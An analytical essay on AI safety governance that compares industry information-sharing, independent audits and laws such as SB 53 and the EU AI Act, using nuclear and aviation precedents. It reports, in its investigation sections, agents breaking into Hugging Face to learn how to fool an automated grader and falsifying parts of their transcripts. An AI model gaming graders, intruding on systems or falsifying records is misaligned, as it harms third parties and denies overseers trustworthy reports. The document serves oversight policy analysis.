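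Frontier AI has few companies, which should make it easier for them to enforce high standards or to protect one another from criticism, depending on what they want. Nuclear executives who met regularly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) put pressure on careless competitors. But the tobacco industry had even fewer companies than the nuclear industry, and that made it easier for them to keep to a common story.

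Rivalry is a larger difference. Most nuclear utilities sold electricity in their own regions under government price controls, so they lost little by helping each other. Airlines compete hard, but data on unsafe landings doesn't help a rival win passengers. An AI developer that let a competitor's engineers inspect its work for two weeks could reveal its next product. The oil spill commission described similar obstacles to an oil industry version of INPO. Michael Bromwich, the head of the federal offshore drilling regulator, warned that companies might be reluctant to allow inspections that revealed confidential technical information to competitors. The commission thought oil executives would need assurances against antitrust claims. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the commission that "Safety is not proprietary", but he seemed to doubt that every part of INPO's approach would suit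 oil drilling.

A neutral host could reduce this problem. MITRE lets airlines learn from each other's data without seeing whose it is. Hiding the source is harder with six FMF members than with dozens of airlines. The host would also need enough money and staff. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, far more than the FMF has.

AI also changes much faster than a power station. A developer may release several models between two INPO-style inspections, so a grade for a particular model would soon be out of date. Inspectors could instead examine how the company works: whether test environments are properly sealed, who responds to alerts, and whether managers hear about warnings. These practices change more slowly than models do, and they matter a great deal. Early warnings inside OpenAI, for example, seem not to have reached the right people before the Hugging Face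 break-in. The FAA similarly had plenty of records of near misses in Washington but didn't act on them.

The lack of an agreed measure of harm may be the hardest difference to overcome. Unplanned scrams were a useful measure because they were common enough to count, had a clear link to serious accidents, and meant much the same thing at every nuclear plant. Chemical plants had to report their emissions by law, and economists used those reports to discover that Responsible Care wasn't working as promised. Frontier developers have no equivalent measure. A count of jailbreaks or of agents that escape their test environments would partly reflect how hard each company looks for them, so the most careful developer could appear the most dangerous.

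Developers could start with measures that don't make careful companies look worse. They could report how long they typically take to fix a problem. They could also run the same monitoring software on a sample of their agents' work and report how often it finds a serious unauthorised action. Neither measure would capture the risk of a biological attack, which may never happen or may happen only once, but counts of emergency reactor shutdowns (scrams) didn't directly measure the risk of a meltdown either.

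The chemical industry is probably the closest match for AI misuse, because most victims of an attack would be neither the developer nor its customers. Frontier safety frameworks also resemble the Responsible Care codes, since each company largely sets its own targets. If outside auditors check only that a developer follows its own framework, AI companies may repeat the experience of chemical companies after 2005. Aviation is a better match for agents that break out of tests or damage customers' systems, because those failures embarrass the developer and can lose it business. Companies therefore have more reason to use each other's warnings about agents than about misuse.

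Unlike the tobacco companies, which denied the danger of their products and hid what they knew, AI developers openly say that their products could cause a catastrophe. They sometimes publish results that make them look bad, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But developers decide what most joint research covers, and much of the potential harm is uncertain or still in the future, so they could call for more research to postpone rules they dislike. Outsiders could guard against this by asking developers in advance which results would lead them to change course, then checking whether they did.

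## How independent audits and legal duties differ from sharing among peers

When developers share safety information with each other, the company that has the problem decides what its rivals hear. In an independent audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims or conduct, with access to evidence and freedom to report what it finds. Under legal duties, someone outside the industry can demand answers and impose consequences. The differences are less clear in practice, because developers agreed on the terms of most of the outside checks they underwent in 2026.

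| | Sharing among peers | Independent audit | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | Competitors in the same group | The auditor, as far as the company or a law allows | A regulator, and sometimes the public |
| Who chooses the questions | The company that sends the information | The auditor, within limits the company may set | Lawmakers and regulators |
| Who may publish | The members, if they agree | The auditor, often after redactions | The company, which must publish some documents, and the regulator |
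| Who can impose a consequence | Other members, by sharing less | Nobody directly | A regulator or court |
| Whose interests it serves | The members', and the public's where they coincide | Those of people who rely on the findings | The public's, as lawmakers see them |

Peers see only what a company shares, while an auditor can check its conclusions against the data behind them. That matters even when the company is honest, because it may have misread its own results. Current laws mostly require summaries and notices, so a regulator may know less about a model than a good auditor does.

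A developer is unlikely to tell its rivals that its managers ignored a warning. An auditor can ask about that, unless the company has excluded the subject from the audit. Lawmakers choose their questions long before an incident and may not foresee the one that matters.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange warnings privately, often for good reason. An auditor's report is more useful to outsiders if the company can't block its publication, and if the auditor can at least disclose that the company removed something. Some laws require companies to publish their safety policies, but authorities usually keep incident reports confidential.

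An auditor can embarrass a company, and customers or lawmakers may act on the findings, but only a public authority can fine an unwilling company or stop its launch.

A warning about a jailbreak helps both the members of a sharing group and the public. Their interests conflict when the same information could lead to a recall, a lawsuit or a stricter law. Auditors and governments have their own interests too. An auditor may want to be invited back, and a government may want its own country's developers to beat foreign competitors.

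### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI let them return twice to ask more questions and fill gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning.

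They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but the agents had worked out within hours how to generate correct answers themselves. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly because of faults in the test, and they wrongly believed that the grader would check how they got their answers.

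The distinction matters to other developers because removing the impossible tasks might have stopped these agents, while guarding the answers more closely would have done little. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small trials. Developers rely on transcripts to find out what their agents did.

OpenAI chose the dates and seven questions for the investigation. Greenblatt (2026) listed subjects that were out of scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's planned repairs. The investigators also couldn't question the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI (2026) said it had encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it.

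OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stood by their findings.

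Readers on the forum LessWrong were less satisfied. In the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one argued that no other industry would call this independent, and wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if companies refused. The complaint about the terms is fair, but the investigation gave the public a better account of the agents' motives than OpenAI's own report did, in 91 pages compared with 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

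OpenAI used the findings in its own report. The investigators could not require OpenAI to change anything, and their remit did not include checking its fixes. Lawmakers, regulators and other developers could act on what the investigators published, but not on what OpenAI kept private.

### The assessment of AI research at Anthropic

In its other large assessment of 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, developers and regulators have less time to deal with one model's risks before the next model arrives.

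METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received access to try out the unreleased models.

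METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On one measure, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

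Anthropic had published a more reassuring account in August, saying that AI was making its research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it said the overall speed-up had plausibly exceeded two. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

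This difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An auditor can judge whether a company has crossed its own threshold, but the company can still change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to its threshold for automated research among the updates to its policy.

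Readers can check little of METR's main conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious safety argument, but a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have thought the published evidence was complete.

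Anthropic and Congress could act on METR's findings, but METR could not. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) urged Congress to subpoena the full evidence. Later that November, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though it isn't clear whether METR's work influenced the decision.

### Testing by government institutes

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a US government institute, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. CAISI has often worked with the UK AI Security Institute. Both institutes can bring in officials who know classified details about weapons, which rival companies and private auditors generally can't see.

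In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another attack, the flaws let someone take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Although this is the company's own account, it includes the tester, the flaw and the time to a fix. The FMF has never given these details for a warning sent through its channel.

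The agreements are voluntary. Neither institute can use them to stop a launch, and a company can withhold a model or some kinds of access to it. Government testers can also lose political support, as CAISI's changes of leadership in 2026 showed.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, which they can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026.

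| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Much the same | Signatories give theirs to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where necessary |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
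| Outside evaluation | Companies must disclose how they use it, but needn't use it | No general audit requirement | Signatories must use it, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under both state laws, the fullest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Officials could learn from these summaries about an unreleased model that is already helping to build its successor, though a summary contains far less information than METR saw.

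The fines differ greatly. In the earlier example, proper testing cost a developer $300 million in lost sales, so a $1 million fine would hardly influence its decision. A developer with worldwide sales of $20 billion could face an EU fine of $600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate one. The main weakness of a voluntary audit is that it requires the company's consent, which the Commission does not need. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how well it uses them.

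The Code is also stricter about outside assessors than the FMF's advice. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless a model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. As long as good evaluators are scarce, companies may use the second exception often. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the AI Act's underlying duties still apply to the company.

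The Hugging Face break-in shows that whether a company must report an incident can depend on how the law defines one. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tampered with records, which seems close to this. But Greenblatt reported that their behavior was mostly aimed at tricking an automated grader and seldom seemed aimed at deceiving people, so a company's lawyers could argue that this provision doesn't apply.

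The EU's definition includes serious cyberattacks, which fits the break-in better. OpenAI could reply that the AI Act regulates models on the European market, and that most of the activity came from a research model the company never meant to release. A company can still warn its rivals while lawyers decide whether it must notify an authority.

### Bills before the US Congress

No federal law imposes comparable duties. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers would have to report only a short list of events, such as ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they happened outside structured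 testing. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but the bill probably would not have required anyone to report the break-in, because it began in a test.

An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in a government testing programme before releasing an advanced model. A company that released one without doing so would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would make testing like CAISI's, which is voluntary, a legal condition of release. The Schiff and Banks antitrust bill would make it legally safer for developers to cooperate but would not require them to.

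### Where audits fall short

Auditors depend on companies for access. METR doesn't take payment for its assessments, but it used about $400,000 in free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, and a company that disliked the result could refuse to cooperate next time. One case suggests that METR can criticise a company and still be invited back. In May, METR (2026) publicly said that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Other companies might react differently.

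The terms also change from one engagement to the next, so the label "independent review" doesn't show how much control the developer had over publication. For METR's Frontier Risk Report in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence to release but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it redacted nothing.

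Anthropic has since improved its terms. In October it gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and it has no right to block their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Neither the METR arrangement nor the accord obliges a developer to give auditors access on terms the auditors choose.

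Few organisations can carry out independent audits. In August, METR was investigating OpenAI and assessing Anthropic at the same time, with only a handful of people. METR also works with the UK AI Security Institute and advises the EU's AI Office, so several authorities may be relying on the same small group's judgement.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine, but financial ties can take other forms. SecureBio has received grants from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic contributes to, and Accenture has had a business partnership with Anthropic since 2025. Neither tie proves bias, but a settled standard would specify which ties are acceptable and which an auditor must disclose.

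A dishonest company could also exploit the review process. METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but acknowledged afterwards that its methods would not have been robust against a developer trying to game the review. The growing amount of evidence makes this harder to fix. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents, mostly running an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. One of these agents failed to make clear that another agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. An auditor could reduce this risk by having a different developer's model read the same transcripts.

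### How sharing can help auditors or displace them

Common tests save an auditor from building every test itself and let it compare companies. Using benchmarks, METR estimated Anthropic's rate of progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An auditor with data from only one company might not have noticed the discrepancy.

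METR has proposed that companies log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation. If developers agreed on how to define and log incidents, an auditor could compare their records. Lawmakers can also use such agreements. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices into their frameworks, which gives the FMF's guidance some legal relevance.

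Companies also use voluntary cooperation to argue for lighter regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The FMF's argument that near misses belong in voluntary channels also supports lighter regulation. California did not accept OpenAI's broad proposal, but SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with suitable federal rules or guidance on incident reporting. Lawmakers also dropped an earlier draft's requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2030. It is unclear how far voluntary programmes influenced that decision, since companies had other objections to audits, including cost.

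So far, sharing doesn't seem to have made developers less willing to admit auditors. All four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report belong to the FMF, although companies that join a safety forum may be more open to outside scrutiny anyway. The greater danger is that lawmakers might accept forum membership as proof of good conduct. They could instead let developers agree on common tests while requiring someone else to run them or check the results.
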